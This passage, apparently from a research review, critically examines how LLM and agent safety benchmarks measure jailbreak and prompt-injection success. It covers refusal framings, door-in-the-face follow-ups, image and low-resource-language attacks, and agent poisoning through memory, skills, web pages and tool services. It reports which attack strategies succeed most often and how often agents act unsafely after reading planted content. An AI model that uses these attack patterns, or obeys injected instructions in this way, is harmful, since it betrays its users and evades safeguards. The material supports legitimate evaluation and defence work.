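Across the 80 claims, the refusal rate ranged from 19.3% to 30.3%. Kanke contrasts this 11-point spread with swings of nearly 100 points between framings, but the two figures aren't comparable because the first averages all four models, including the two that hardly ever refuse, and the second comes from GPT-5.5 alone. The last column of the table averages each framing across all four models and gives a spread of about 46 points, which is still about four times the spread across claims.

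These models do respond to content. The claims only supply a topic, and a sensible policy would treat deflecting a remark about Mount Everest almost the same as deflecting one about Lake Baikal, since both do little damage. The requested trick is closer to the harm, and changing it within a single framing could change refusal by more than 80 points, with personal attacks refused most. The trick may not explain the whole difference, though, because only the personal-attack prompts had to name an opponent.

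Kanke warns that the framings change role, output format, target and stated intent together. Two pairs of rows allow a much cleaner comparison, because the campaign version differs from the plain version by only one opening sentence. When the request named no trick, that sentence raised GPT-5.5's refusals from 2.0% to 90.8% but Claude's only from 67.5% to 72.0%. When the request did name a trick, the sentence had a large effect on both models. So a tester can't measure the effect of even a one-sentence change once and apply the result elsewhere. The rise in refusals isn't obviously a mistake, since a campaign gives the manipulation a real audience.

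Models almost never refused requests that used the teaching frame, but between 89% and 99% of the replies named the trick alongside the example. The frame is therefore less of a bypass than the refusal rate alone would imply, because manipulation is less deceptive when it is labelled, although a user could easily delete the label. Two judge models agreed on 98.9% of refusal classifications, but no human checked them, and Kanke treats the finer distinctions between kinds of compliance as provisional.

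### The effect of an earlier refusal

An experiment can also keep the wording of a request and change only what comes before it. In the door-in-the-face technique from social psychology, a person makes a large request, is refused, and then makes a smaller one. In the original 1975 field experiment, the technique raised people's agreement to the smaller request from 16.7% to 50%. Jordan tested it on nine models with 60 requests, each asking for one negative opinion about a class of real institutions, such as which one deserved a particular criticism. The larger version of each request asked for a full ranking, presented as objective fact, with an insult for anyone who disagreed.

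Jordan ran each condition ten times per item, and the final request was identical in every condition. The table shows the share of runs in which the model complied with that request.

| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After refusing the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
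| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from similar rates and moved in opposite directions. The changes were statistically significant for seven of the nine models, but not for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3 Flash. The direction of the change wasn't related to model size or capability. A team that tried this strategy only on Gemini 3.1 Pro would conclude that it makes a model more cautious, but it makes Opus 5 less cautious.

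The choice of baseline mattered as much as the strategy. Asking a harmless question on the same topic first lowered compliance with the next request on all nine models, by about 18 points when pooled. Using the harmless question as the baseline would compare conversations of equal length, but it would make GPT-5.6 Sol, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro appear more compliant after refusing the larger request, even though all three complied less than when asked directly. Jordan calculates that this choice would change the conclusion for five of the nine models.

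In a fourth condition, the model first refused a large request on an unrelated topic. Every model complied more often when the large request was related, by between 0.7 and 22.8 points. Retreating to a smaller version of a refused request therefore seems to increase compliance on every model, but the effect of the refusal itself varies. An unrelated refusal raised Opus 5's compliance by 16.8 points and lowered Haiku 4.5's by 30.5.

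These were mildly awkward opinions, and Jordan selected items that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four tries. The technique didn't make any model significantly more compliant with requests that the models had refused on public benchmarks, most of which were for something usable such as instructions or code. Opus 5's compliance with those requests fell by 13.3 points. The experiment is good evidence that context affects whether models refuse, but it gives no reason to think that this strategy extracts dangerous help.

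### Adding an image

In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2025) expected attacks with images to work better than text alone, because earlier research had described images as a persistent weak point in the safety of models that accept them. They recruited 26 red-teamers, who wrote 726 prompts in 363 pairs. The two prompts in each pair used the same strategy, one with an image and one without. The harms were illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Seventeen annotators rated 2,904 responses from four models on a five-point scale of harm, without knowing which model had written a response or whether the prompt contained an image.

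Text alone had a slightly higher ASR, at 35% against 31%. The same team later gave the identical prompts to a successor of each model and had twelve annotators rate the responses, bringing the total to 82,256 ratings.

| Model in the first round | ASR with image | ASR text only | Successor | ASR with image | ASR text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 30% | GPT-5 | 27% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 7% | 14% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 20% |
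| Pixtral 12B | 61% | 64% | Pixtral Large | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 45% | 32% | Qwen Omni | 35% | 33% |

Image ASR was clearly higher than text ASR for only one of the eight models, Alibaba's Qwen VL Plus. The two rates were nearly equal for GPT-5 and Qwen Omni, and text alone worked better on both generations of Mistral's Pixtral models. The effect of the medium also changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5. GPT-4o was far more resistant to the image versions than to the text versions, but in GPT-5 image ASR more than tripled while text ASR hardly changed, which nearly closed the gap.

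Ford and colleagues define ASR as the proportion of prompts that drew at least one harmful response, but their figures match the share of individual ratings above "not at all harmful". The figures therefore include responses that an annotator rated mildly harmful, which the scale describes as having a negligible impact. The pattern holds when only the two most severe ratings are counted. The rate is then 16% with images and 19% without, and Qwen VL Plus is still the exception, at 24% with images and 17% without.

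The comparison between generations is less reliable than the comparison within each, because the second round used a different group of annotators and the statistical model fitted to all the ratings did not fully converge. The follow-up's text also gives much lower first-round rates for GPT-4o and Claude than its results table. The newer GPT and Claude models refused outright less often than their predecessors, which may be why their ASR rose.

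In 211 of the 363 pairs, the red-teamer left the harmful request in the text and attached a harmless picture. Only 89 image prompts placed the text inside the picture, and 63 combined a harmful picture with harmless text. More than half the experiment therefore tested harmful requests that the model could read as ordinary text. There is little reason to expect a harmless picture to get such a request past a model trained on harmful text, and the picture might even make the request harder to fulfil.

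Some pairs also differ in more than medium. In one, the text version names a singer whose home address the user wants, while the image version shows her photograph instead, so the model has to identify her first. In one of the examples that Ford and colleagues gave their red-teamers, the image version shows the product the user asks about, but the text version never says what it is. Such differences could shift the result in either direction, which makes any precise estimate of the medium's effect less reliable. Even allowing for them, the results still don't support the claim that adding an image always makes an attack more effective.

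### Translating the request and rendering it as an image

In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) put the whole request in an image. They translated harmful prompts from AttaQ, a public English dataset, into six other languages. They gave each prompt to three models both as plain text and as an image showing the same words in black on white, with no accompanying text. They drew three samples of 140 prompts and used the same prompts in every language. The table gives the average ASR for plain text, then the ASR for the image.

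| Language | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2-VL 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% → 5% | 11% → 4% | 2% → 3% |
| Spanish | 1% → 10% | 2% → 4% | 1% → 2% |
| French | 1% → 13% | 4% → 8% | 1% → 4% |
| German | 2% → 19% | 5% → 5% | 4% → 7% |
| Czech | 1% → 15% | 4% → 19% | 2% → 22% |
| Slovenian | 2% → 21% | 5% → 22% | 9% → 29% |
| Valencian | 1% → 32% | 3% → 6% | 5% → 16% |

Translating plain text prompts made little difference. GPT-4.1 mini complied with 1% to 2% of them in every language, and Llama 4 Scout was most vulnerable in English. The large increases came from combining an image with a language that has less training text, such as Slovenian or Valencian. A team that tested only translated text and English images would have found almost nothing with either, and would have missed the 32% attack success rate against GPT-4.1 mini when the two were combined.

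This removes much of the apparent conflict with Ford and colleagues, whose prompts were all in American English. In Derner and Batistič's English tests, an image raised ASR by four points for one model and one point for another, and lowered it by seven points for the third. Neither study supports a large, general image effect in English. Derner and Batistič do find such an effect outside English, where Ford and colleagues did not test.

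The translations came from machine translation tools, and the authors checked only a sample. A clumsy sentence could confuse a model or make a request look more innocent, so comparisons between languages are uncertain. Comparing text with images within a language is more reliable, since both versions contain the same translation, errors included. But an image without instructions leaves the model to guess what the user wants. When GPT-4.1 mini received Slovenian prompts as images, 21% of its replies were harmful and 54% were refusals, so at least a quarter were neither. In some of those replies, the model may have failed to read the image or recognize it as a request.

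Derner and Batistič also added a well-known jailbreak instruction to both forms. On Llama 4 Scout, this nearly doubled the ASR for English text, from 11% to 21%. On GPT-4.1 mini, it never raised the ASR for images in any language and usually lowered it, for example from 32% to 21% in Valencian. Perhaps the instruction made the attack easier for the model to detect. A strategy that raises the ASR with one carrier can lower it with another, so testing each strategy on only one carrier and each carrier with only one strategy won't show how they interact.

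These results date from June 2025, and a single judge model scored the replies. The plain-text finding agrees fairly well with the low ASR that Broomfield and colleagues reported for Welsh and Tamil on two Gemini models. The early result that rare languages jailbroke GPT-4 may therefore no longer hold for text in many newer models, but seven languages in the Latin alphabet are a narrow basis for that conclusion.

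### Benchmarks built from parallel versions

*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) covers many more forms than the studies so far, which compare two or a few. It puts each of 972 harmful requests into 24 forms, using text, images, video, speech and combinations of them, for a total of 23,328 test cases. The version prepared for a November 2026 conference tests eleven models that accept sound and vision, including four from Google's Gemini family.

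Producing 24 versions of one harm is easy when the medium only carries words. Pan and colleagues checked pictures of text with character recognition and spoken text with speech recognition, and corrected the mismatches. Generated pictures and videos were harder. Two models compared each one with the original request and accepted 81% of the pictures and 73% of the videos on the first attempt. The most common reason for rejection was a missing object. After a second attempt, three people settled the remaining 96 cases. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) describes a similar dataset that avoids this problem by rendering the words of the request as speech, a still image or a video. These versions match the original more closely, but they test whether a model resists written and spoken requests and leave out harm that a picture shows without words.

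To keep incomprehension from looking like safety, Pan and colleagues asked each model a separate, harmless question about what it perceived, and scored safety only on the inputs that the model described correctly:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{understood}}=\frac{N_{\text{harmful and understood}}}{N_{\text{understood}}}$$

The table gives this rate for six of the eleven models, averaged over forms that use one medium, forms that pair text with one other medium, and forms that combine text, sound and vision.

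| Model | One medium | Two media | Three media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9% | 25.6% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% |
| Unified-IO2 | 60.3% | 57.8% | 64.9% |

All eleven models had a higher rate with three media than with one, and ten had a higher rate with two than with one. The one-medium column includes requests made entirely through an image or a video, so the increase seems to come from combining media, not just from using a non-text medium. In the two-media forms, the text refers to something harmful in the picture, video or recording, and the model has to combine the two to work out what the user wants. Most of the image prompts in Ford and colleagues' study stated the whole harmful request in the text, which may be why images had so little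 effect there.

The Gemini results also show that one generation's results are a poor predictor of the next's. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the newer Gemini 3 Pro were almost equally resistant to requests in one medium, but with three media Gemini 3 Pro's rate was more than twice as high.

Pan and colleagues compute a consistency score for each model as $e^{-5\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its safety score over the 24 forms. VITA-1.5 has a consistency score of 0.42, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.17 on a safety scale from 0 to 1. Unified-IO2 has the highest consistency score, 0.83, because it is unsafe in nearly every form.

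They also tried to repair the weakness by converting existing safety-training data into more media. The same amount of data helped less as the combinations became more complex, which suggests that some combinations also require reasoning that is difficult for the model. More examples may not easily teach that reasoning, although on the simplest reading of mismatched generalisation, training on a form should be enough to restore refusal in it.

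MLCommons, an organisation that develops shared measures for the AI industry, uses its AILuminate benchmark to grade a system's safety on ordinary hazardous prompts, then again with publicly known jailbreaks applied. The difference between the two results is the system's "resilience gap", which MLCommons reports for each type of hazard and overall. According to MLCommons's introduction to the benchmark, both stages use the same grading rubric, so a change of scoring rule can't produce the gap. All 39 models tested did worse under attack than on plain prompts.

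That is broad evidence that elicitation strategies work, but it is hard to draw more specific conclusions from it. The overall gap combines many attacks, and a system could have a small gap because its developer trained it on these well-known jailbreaks. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, the text part of the benchmark, withholds the systems' names, so outsiders can't compare a system's gap with other evidence about it. The text-and-image part is less developed and takes its plain-prompt baseline from a different test suite, so a larger gap for images than for text would not show that images caused the difference.

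### Changed harms and misunderstood requests

Rewriting a request can remove the harm while keeping the topic. In a separate experiment, Jordan studied requests for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send, that models refused on some attempts and not on others. For 265 of them, Jordan obtained a version that asked for an explanation of the same topic and gave it to the model four times. The models answered 263 of the 265 rewritten requests on every attempt. If rewriting had made no difference, they would have answered about 29 on every attempt by chance.

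An explanation of how a kind of fraud works is much less useful to a fraudster than a script for committing it, so it would be misleading to treat the two versions as the same harm and report this as an almost perfect jailbreak. To check for such differences, Jordan had two models judge what a fully cooperative answer would give the user. They saw each request without any system's response, so the results couldn't influence the labels. Such judgements are difficult, and on one set of 399 items, two judge models agreed only 76% of the time on whether an answer would be usable or merely informative.

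The experiment also lacks a control for phrasing. Any rewriting changes the wording as well as what is requested, and Jordan has not yet tested paraphrases that ask for the same usable content. With 263 successes out of 265, phrasing is unlikely to account for much of the effect, but its share is unknown.

Pan and colleagues exclude the requests that a model misunderstood. This keeps misunderstandings out of the rates, but the rates for two media may then cover different sets of harms. Suppose a model understands 900 of the 972 requests as text but only 500 as noisy video. If the 500 are mostly simple requests with one obvious object, the comparison is no longer matched. The researchers also test understanding with a separate question, so a model may describe a scene correctly and still not connect it with the instruction that refers to it.

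A tester can restore the match by counting only the harms that the model understood in both forms. This shrinks the sample and narrows the range of harms it represents. When Pan and colleagues generated pictures and videos, about a quarter of the failures were ambiguous depictions of abstract ideas, and a model may well struggle with such pictures even after they pass a check. Frauds and privacy violations that are hard to draw would then drop out more often than weapons and drugs, and the tester would learn little about them from the comparison.

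## Agent benchmarks that combine carriers, strategies and harms

Most of the experiments on wording, medium and language tested single replies. An agent can receive a harmful instruction through many more entry points, and it can act on the instruction while still producing the document its user wanted. Several recent benchmarks try to cover these possibilities by labelling every case with a harm, a strategy and often a carrier. They provide strong evidence that agents often act unsafely, but it is much harder to tell from them whether the carrier or the strategy explains why one attack works and another fails.

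### How a case is built and scored

Zhou and colleagues derived the 328 cases of AgentS4D from 76 ordinary office tasks in an existing benchmark. Each task has files, a document for the agent to produce and a check that the agent has produced it. Each case keeps these and adds malicious content at one of six entry points, such as an external skill (a reusable package of instructions and scripts that the agent can load). The content uses one of six strategies and is meant to cause one of nine harms, from leaking data to contaminating the agent's stored state.

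Six entry points, six strategies and nine harms give 324 possible cells, so the 328 cases average about one per cell, but some cells hold several cases and others hold none. The simulated attacker knows the task and the harness but writes the content only once and can't watch the run.

Zhou and colleagues decide before each run what evidence will make it unsafe. In one case, a tool service falsely claims authority for an exception to company procedure. The run is unsafe if the agent writes a waiver into its report, records a bypassed approval or confirms the exception to the service. After the run, a program hidden from the agent checks the files, logs and service records. Fixing the evidence in advance stops the researchers from deciding, after seeing odd behaviour, that it was the harm they had in mind.

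However, the threshold varies with the harm. An attempted command counts as unauthorised access or privilege escalation even if the system blocks it. Data leakage usually counts only if the data appears in an output, an outside service's records or stored state. A lower rate for leakage than for unauthorised access would therefore not prove that agents guard data more carefully.

The researchers ran every case once on each of 20 harness-model pairs in July 2026, for 6,560 runs. The four harnesses were Claude Code, Codex and two open-source ones, OpenClaw and Hermes. The five models were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Plus, GPT-5.5, MiniMax-M3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each run ended in one of five states:

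- $U$: 4,461 unsafe runs
- $D$: 356 safe runs in which the agent recognised the risk and acted against it
- $E$: 1,072 safe runs in which the agent met the malicious content but showed no explicit defence
- $N$: 543 safe runs with neither an explicit defence nor confirmed contact
- $I$: 128 inconclusive runs, mostly because files failed to export

The ordinary ASR divides the unsafe runs by all runs, and the conditional ASR leaves out the last two groups:

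$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{U}{U+D+E+N+I}=\frac{4461}{6560}=68.0\%$$

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{cond}}=\frac{U}{U+D+E}=\frac{4461}{5889}=75.75\%$$

The first figure estimates how often planted content leads to an unsafe run. The second comes closer to measuring how often an agent acts unsafely after encountering that content. Runs in which the agent never opens a poisoned web page lower the first figure but don't affect the second.

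The conditional rate can therefore make equal results look different. Qwen3.7-Plus was unsafe in 168 of 328 runs in both Hermes and Codex, but its conditional ASR was 58.13% in Hermes and 63.88% in Codex, because more of its safe Codex runs lacked confirmed contact and were excluded from the calculation. A classifier also labelled 76 of its Hermes runs as containing an explicit defence, but only 7 of its Codex runs. That gap may reflect a real difference in behaviour, or only a difference in how much of the agent's reasoning each harness records.

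Unsafe runs passed the check for completing the user's task 97.38% of the time, compared with 91.02% for safe runs. A user who only looked for the finished document would usually notice nothing wrong. Some of these checks are lenient, though. For the employee conduct manual described earlier, any nonempty file in the right place passes, so passing doesn't mean the agent did the job well.

### Rates by entry point and strategy

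The conditional ASR exceeded 62% for every entry point. The last column of the table gives the ordinary ASR, calculated from the benchmark's published counts.

| Entry point | Cases | Conditional ASR | ASR over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool service | 30 | 62.27% | 55.8% |
| Uploaded file | 85 | 64.50% | 59.4% |
| User's message | 55 | 76.52% | 73.2% |
| Web page | 69 | 78.31% | 63.0% |
| External skill | 52 | 86.51% | 75.9% |
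| Long-term memory | 37 | 91.83% | 88.1% |

Web pages look slightly more dangerous than user messages on the conditional rate, but clearly less dangerous on the ordinary rate. The conditional rate excludes about a fifth of the web-page runs, mostly because the agent had no confirmed contact with the page. The ordinary rate is probably the better guide for a team deciding which channel to secure first, as long as its agents visit pages about as often as the tested agents did.

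Conditional ASR varied less across strategies, from 68.73% for direct orders to override the task to 81.84% for instructions that waited for a trigger condition. It was 69.30% for false authority, 75.00% for encoded instructions, and 79.24% each for false urgency and covert embedding, which places an instruction where a reader is likely to overlook it.

The differences grow when Zhou and colleagues combine the two labels. Covert embedding had a conditional ASR of 98.66% through external skills and 46.53% through tool services. For encoded instructions, the rates were 93.97% and 40.59%. When the harm was reconnaissance of internal systems through an external skill, covert embedding reached 97.53% and a direct override 64.38%. The researchers conclude from results like these that a system may resist one version of a harm and fail on another, and that evaluators should test each harm across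 several carriers and strategies.

The recommendation is sensible, but these gaps are weak evidence for it because each cell pools different cases. The skill cases come from 18 office tasks and the tool-service cases from 27, so a gap between them could reflect differences in the tasks, in how well the malicious content is written, or in how easily the cases trigger the scoring rule.

### Cases that share a task, a strategy and a harm

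Zhou and colleagues recognised this problem and looked for more similar cases. They found 32 groups, called strata, that each spanned at least two carriers but kept the office task, strategy and harm label the same. These strata contain 66 cases from 19 tasks. For each harness-model pair in each stratum, they subtracted the lowest carrier ASR from the highest. The average gap was 40.63 percentage points (95% interval 32.90 to 49.29), which they present as evidence that the carrier effect persists when cases are partially matched.

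The average gap of 40.63 points can't support that conclusion, because each carrier has only one case per stratum. Thirty of the strata compare two carriers and two compare three, which accounts for all 66 cases. Every harness-model pair ran each case once, so for each pair, a carrier's ASR within a stratum is either 0% or 100%, and the gap is either 0 or 100 points. The average means only that the carriers received different verdicts in 260 of 640 comparisons.

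Single runs would often disagree even if the carrier made no difference. Suppose two carriers have the same probability $p$ of an unsafe run, and the runs are independent. The expected gap is the probability that exactly one of them is unsafe:

$$E[\text{gap}] = 2p(1-p)$$

With $p=0.7$, close to the benchmark's overall ASR, the gap expected by chance is 42 points, or about 43 after allowing for the two strata with three carriers. The observed gap is no larger. An interval well above zero doesn't rule out chance either, because a gap can't be negative and chance alone would also produce such an interval. The paper reports no chance baseline.

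The 42-point figure is an illustration, not an estimate of the noise in this benchmark. If most cases almost always succeeded or almost always failed on a given system, chance would produce much smaller gaps, under 10 points with $p=0.95$. Finding out which situation applies requires running the same case on the same system several times.

The direction of the differences is more informative, because averaging over 20 harness-model pairs tends to cancel chance differences in opposite directions. The table lists the comparisons based on at least three strata.

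| Carriers compared | Strata | Tasks | ASR, first | ASR, second | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's message, uploaded file | 3 | 3 | 51.67% | 65.00% | +13.33 (−30.00 to 85.00) |
| User's message, web page | 9 | 5 | 81.11% | 59.44% | −21.67 (−41.00 to −14.23) |
| Uploaded file, web page | 5 | 5 | 69.00% | 68.00% | −1.00 (−32.00 to 30.00) |
| Uploaded file, external skill | 5 | 4 | 63.00% | 82.00% | +19.00 (0.00 to 47.50) |
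| Uploaded file, long-term memory | 3 | 3 | 73.33% | 93.33% | +20.00 (−10.00 to 70.00) |
| Web page, external skill | 5 | 2 | 32.00% | 73.00% | +41.00 (25.00 to 51.67) |
| Web page, long-term memory | 3 | 2 | 61.67% | 96.67% | +35.00 (30.00 to 37.50) |

Each carrier had 100 runs, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gap between web pages and skills. The cause could be the carrier or the wording, since each carrier has only five cases. Three of the five strata come from one task, the employee manual. The comparison also lacks a control set of paired cases with the same carrier and different wording. If success rates within those pairs also differed by 40 points, there would be no reason to attribute the gap to the carrier in particular.

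All three intervals that exclude zero involve web pages. This analysis uses the ordinary ASR, which counts a run as safe if the agent never opened the page, so web pages may look safer partly because agents didn't read them.

The matching is also less exact than it sounds, because it relies on labels. The rule puts the manual's memo and web-page versions that use false authority in the same stratum, even though they would leak different data.

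No stratum compares external skills with tool services, the pair with the largest gap in the pooled results. Tool services appear in only three matched comparisons, each with a single stratum. They had the higher ASR in all three, despite ranking last in the pooled results: 90% against 40% for a user's message, 50% against 15% for an uploaded file and 90% against 10% for a web page. Three comparisons that may share a case are too little evidence for a new ranking, but they are reason to give the pooled ranking little weight. The researchers ran no equivalent analysis for strategies, so the gap between 97.53% and 64.38% has no matched support either.

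### Removing one link from an attack

A tester can learn more about cause by taking one part out of an attack and leaving the rest in place. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSafe*, did this for attacks that persist between sessions. The attacker's content enters the system, the agent stores it somewhere, and a later, harmless request leads the agent to use what it stored. Their benchmark also happens to have 328 cases, written separately from Zhou and colleagues' and expanded from 79 designs. The cases cover seven kinds of persistent carrier:

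- memory
- skills
- tool services
- memory that the agent turns into a skill
- work handed to a subagent (a second agent that the first one starts)
- session summaries
- files shared between workspaces

For the experiment with controls, Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 279 cases that they could run in all five conditions.

| Condition | ASR |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 25.8% |
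| Harmless content replaces the attacker's | 0.4% |
| The content does not persist | 2.5% |
| The later request never comes | 0.0% |
| Someone cleans the stored content before the later request | 1.8% |

Since the same cases appear in every row, differences between cases can't explain the drop. A fall from about 72 successes to seven or fewer is also far too large for chance. This is good evidence that the attacks worked through the stored content, and that the scoring rule wasn't counting accidents in the ordinary task as successes. The row without a later request is the least surprising, because the cases place the harm in that last step. The result comes from a single harness-model pair, which the researchers chose because it left the most room for a drop. It also doesn't show whether memory is a riskier carrier than a skill, since the controls remove links from the chain rather than moving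 the same content from one carrier to another.

Zhang and colleagues also record how far each attack got. Their scale runs from no contact with the poisoned content, through exposure, influence, survival into the later session and an unsafe attempt, to a confirmed violation. A run scores 100 points if the agent never touched the content, 20 if it made an unsafe attempt without evidence of success, 10 if a violation was confirmed, and 0 if the full chain was also proven. A higher average means the system stopped attacks earlier.

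The score and the ASR can rank systems in opposite orders. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol had the best average score of the seven main configurations, 62.3, and an ASR of 3.96%. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 58.7 but had an ASR of 1.27%. Codex stopped attacks earlier on average but let more of them through to the end. Which system is safer depends partly on the weights used in the score, which the researchers chose and which don't measure damage.

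Results varied by carrier here too. Codex led on five of the seven carriers, including memory and tool services, but had the lowest score for skills, 47.0 against Claude Code's 70.0. Each carrier's score is an average over different cases, so the scores don't isolate the carrier's effect within one system. Comparing the two systems on skills is fairer because both faced the same cases. This comparison suggests that a ranking of systems based on memory attacks would not hold for skills.

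HarnessSafe reports far lower ASRs than AgentS4D, partly because it doesn't count an unsafe attempt as a success. The two benchmarks also start at different points in the attack. Zhou and colleagues load the poisoned memory before the run, so their 91.83% ASR for long-term memory applies only once an attacker has managed to poison it.

### Planting an instruction and acting on it later

*AUTOREDCLAW* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured these two stages separately. Its system uses a language model to generate attacks and the files and web applications needed to run them. The researchers kept a fixed benchmark of 330 cases from the system's output. In 150 of them, the agent's stored state starts clean, and the attack succeeds if outside content gets the agent to save a malicious instruction or install a malicious skill. In another 150, the instruction is already in place, and the attack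 succeeds if the agent acts on it during a later task. The last 30 are ordinary indirect injections within one session.

Some strategies had very different success rates for planting and triggering. What Li and colleagues call poisoned memory propagation succeeded in 19.0% of planting runs and 66.7% of triggering runs on OpenClaw, and in 23.8% and 69.0% on Nanobot, another open-source harness. On three harnesses, strategies that exploit ambiguity in a user interface worked well for planting but less well for triggering. A red team would therefore underrate the memory attacks if it tested only planting, and would overlook the interface attacks if it tested only agents that were already poisoned.

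The stages use different cases, and 150 cases across 12 strategies is about a dozen per strategy, so the exact sizes of these shifts are uncertain. Part of the memory result may also follow from the definition, since a strategy that depends on the agent reusing poisoned memory is less likely to work before the memory is poisoned. Still, the shifts went in the same direction in all five harnesses that Li and colleagues compared, which makes a general difference between the stages plausible.

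The results also depended on which stored file was attacked. Averaged over harnesses, the file that describes the agent's persona was the easiest text file to poison, with an ASR of 42.7%. The file of standing instructions was the most dangerous once poisoned, at 50.9%. Malicious skills were usually the hardest to plant, because the agent has to fetch and install a package. ZeroClaw, a harness designed for security, was an exception. Planting succeeded in 46.7% of the skill cases with GPT-5.4 and 53.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but in 0% to 6.7% of the cases for each of the four text files with either model. Each rate is based on 30 cases, and the skill cases aren't matched to the others, but a team that tested only text files would have found ZeroClaw nearly immune with these models.

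The overall attack success rates (ASR) in this benchmark are high by design, because Li and colleagues kept a case only if the attack had already succeeded against a trial agent (by default, DeepSeek-V4-Pro running in OpenClaw). After 1,500 generated attempts, about 20% of planting cases and 46% of triggering cases had qualified. They present the high ASR as a sign that the benchmark is better than older ones, but selecting attacks that work would raise the ASR of any benchmark. The rates are more useful for comparing systems on the same cases than for estimating how often a typical attack succeeds.

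This selection also gives a rough idea of how repeatable the attacks are. In the final benchmark, 81.3% of the planting cases and 90.7% of the triggering cases succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw. If the trial and the final test used the same setup, up to a fifth of the attacks that had worked once failed the next time. Variation of that size would produce many of the disagreements between single runs that Zhou and colleagues attribute to carriers.

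### Ten harms by ten strategies

*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on harm and strategy. Its benchmark has 2,653 cases, each labelled with one of ten harms and one of ten strategies. In each case, a series of individually plausible steps adds up to something harmful. The labels don't separate carriers from strategies. One "strategy" places instructions in files that the agent reads and another hides the harm in the software's build process, and both depend heavily on the carrier.

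One of the ten strategies is a direct request, which provides a baseline that many benchmarks lack. The more elaborate strategies often failed to beat it. With GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, direct requests had an attack success rate (ASR) of 92.8%, the highest of the ten strategies. The same model in IFlow, a harness for multi-step workflows, complied with 96.9% of direct requests, again the highest rate.

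With Qwen3-32B in OpenClaw, direct requests had the lowest ASR, 40.2%, compared with 78.0% for instructions placed in files and 87.0% for attacks through the build process. In IFlow, the same model complied with 87.6% of direct requests but only 47.3% of attacks through files. The direct and file-based cases differ, so neither gap alone measures the effect of strategy. But the published percentages suggest that both harnesses received the same cases. If so, differences between the cases can't easily explain why the order of the two strategies reversed when the harness changed. A strategy ranking from one harness may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same model.

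Feng and colleagues test each harm with each strategy, but they report results by harm and by strategy separately, not for each combination. Readers therefore can't learn whether, for example, false debugging requests are especially good at obtaining stolen credentials.

The step-by-step structure also affects scoring. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in IFlow, the judge found harm in 23.5% of cases after the first step and 67.6% after the third. Llama Guard 3, the text classifier that missed most persuasion attacks in Zhao and colleagues' tests, flagged 4.1% of first steps and 27.0% of full sequences. A classifier that checks each step alone would miss most of these cases, because the individual steps contain little objectionable content.

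A single judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, scores the runs. Its input includes the attacker's goal and the name of the strategy along with the record of the run. Including this information, which identifies the run as an attack, could make the judge more likely to label it harmful. The paper also doesn't explain why the ASR for full runs of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in Claude Code is 57.8% in one table and 43.0% in another.

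### Safety as a property of the harness-model pair

AgentHazard also provides some of the clearest evidence that the harness affects safety. Feng and colleagues ran the same models in three harnesses and measured these overall ASRs.

| Model | Claude Code | OpenClaw | IFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 24.6% | 71.1% | 90.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 78.3% | 50.0% | 84.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 82.9% | 70.8% | 89.0% |
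| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.4% | 24.1% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 57.8% | 64.1% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 65.6% | 63.0% | 82.4% |

In Claude Code, Kimi-K2 looks much safer than its successor, but in OpenClaw it looks much less safe. Feng and colleagues write that attack success rates were consistently lower in Claude Code than in the other two harnesses, but by their own figures this is false for three of the six models. No harness in the table is the safest one for every model.

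Some of the low rates may reflect incompetence. Qwen3-32B had an ASR between 0% and 2% for every strategy in Claude Code, against 82.4% overall in IFlow. It may have been unable to operate Claude Code's tools, which is a simpler explanation than that it resisted almost everything in one harness and very little in the other. Feng and colleagues don't explain the difference or report how often the models completed harmless tasks, which would help to settle the matter. The same doubt applies to Kimi-K2's 24.6%.

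In AgentS4D, where agents completed nearly all the tasks, the harness made less difference. Averaged over models, the conditional ASR ranged only from 73.16% for OpenClaw to 78.79% for Codex, and the uncertainty intervals overlapped. Averaged over harnesses, it ranged from 60.15% for Qwen3.7-Plus to 90.67% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The harness mattered for some models and hardly at all for others. GPT-5.5's ordinary ASR stayed between 64.6% and 66.5% in all four harnesses, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ranged from 76.5% to 89.9%. Qwen3.7-Plus had the lowest conditional rate in every harness. These results support a weaker claim than Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that safety depends on how the harness and model work together "rather than on either component alone".

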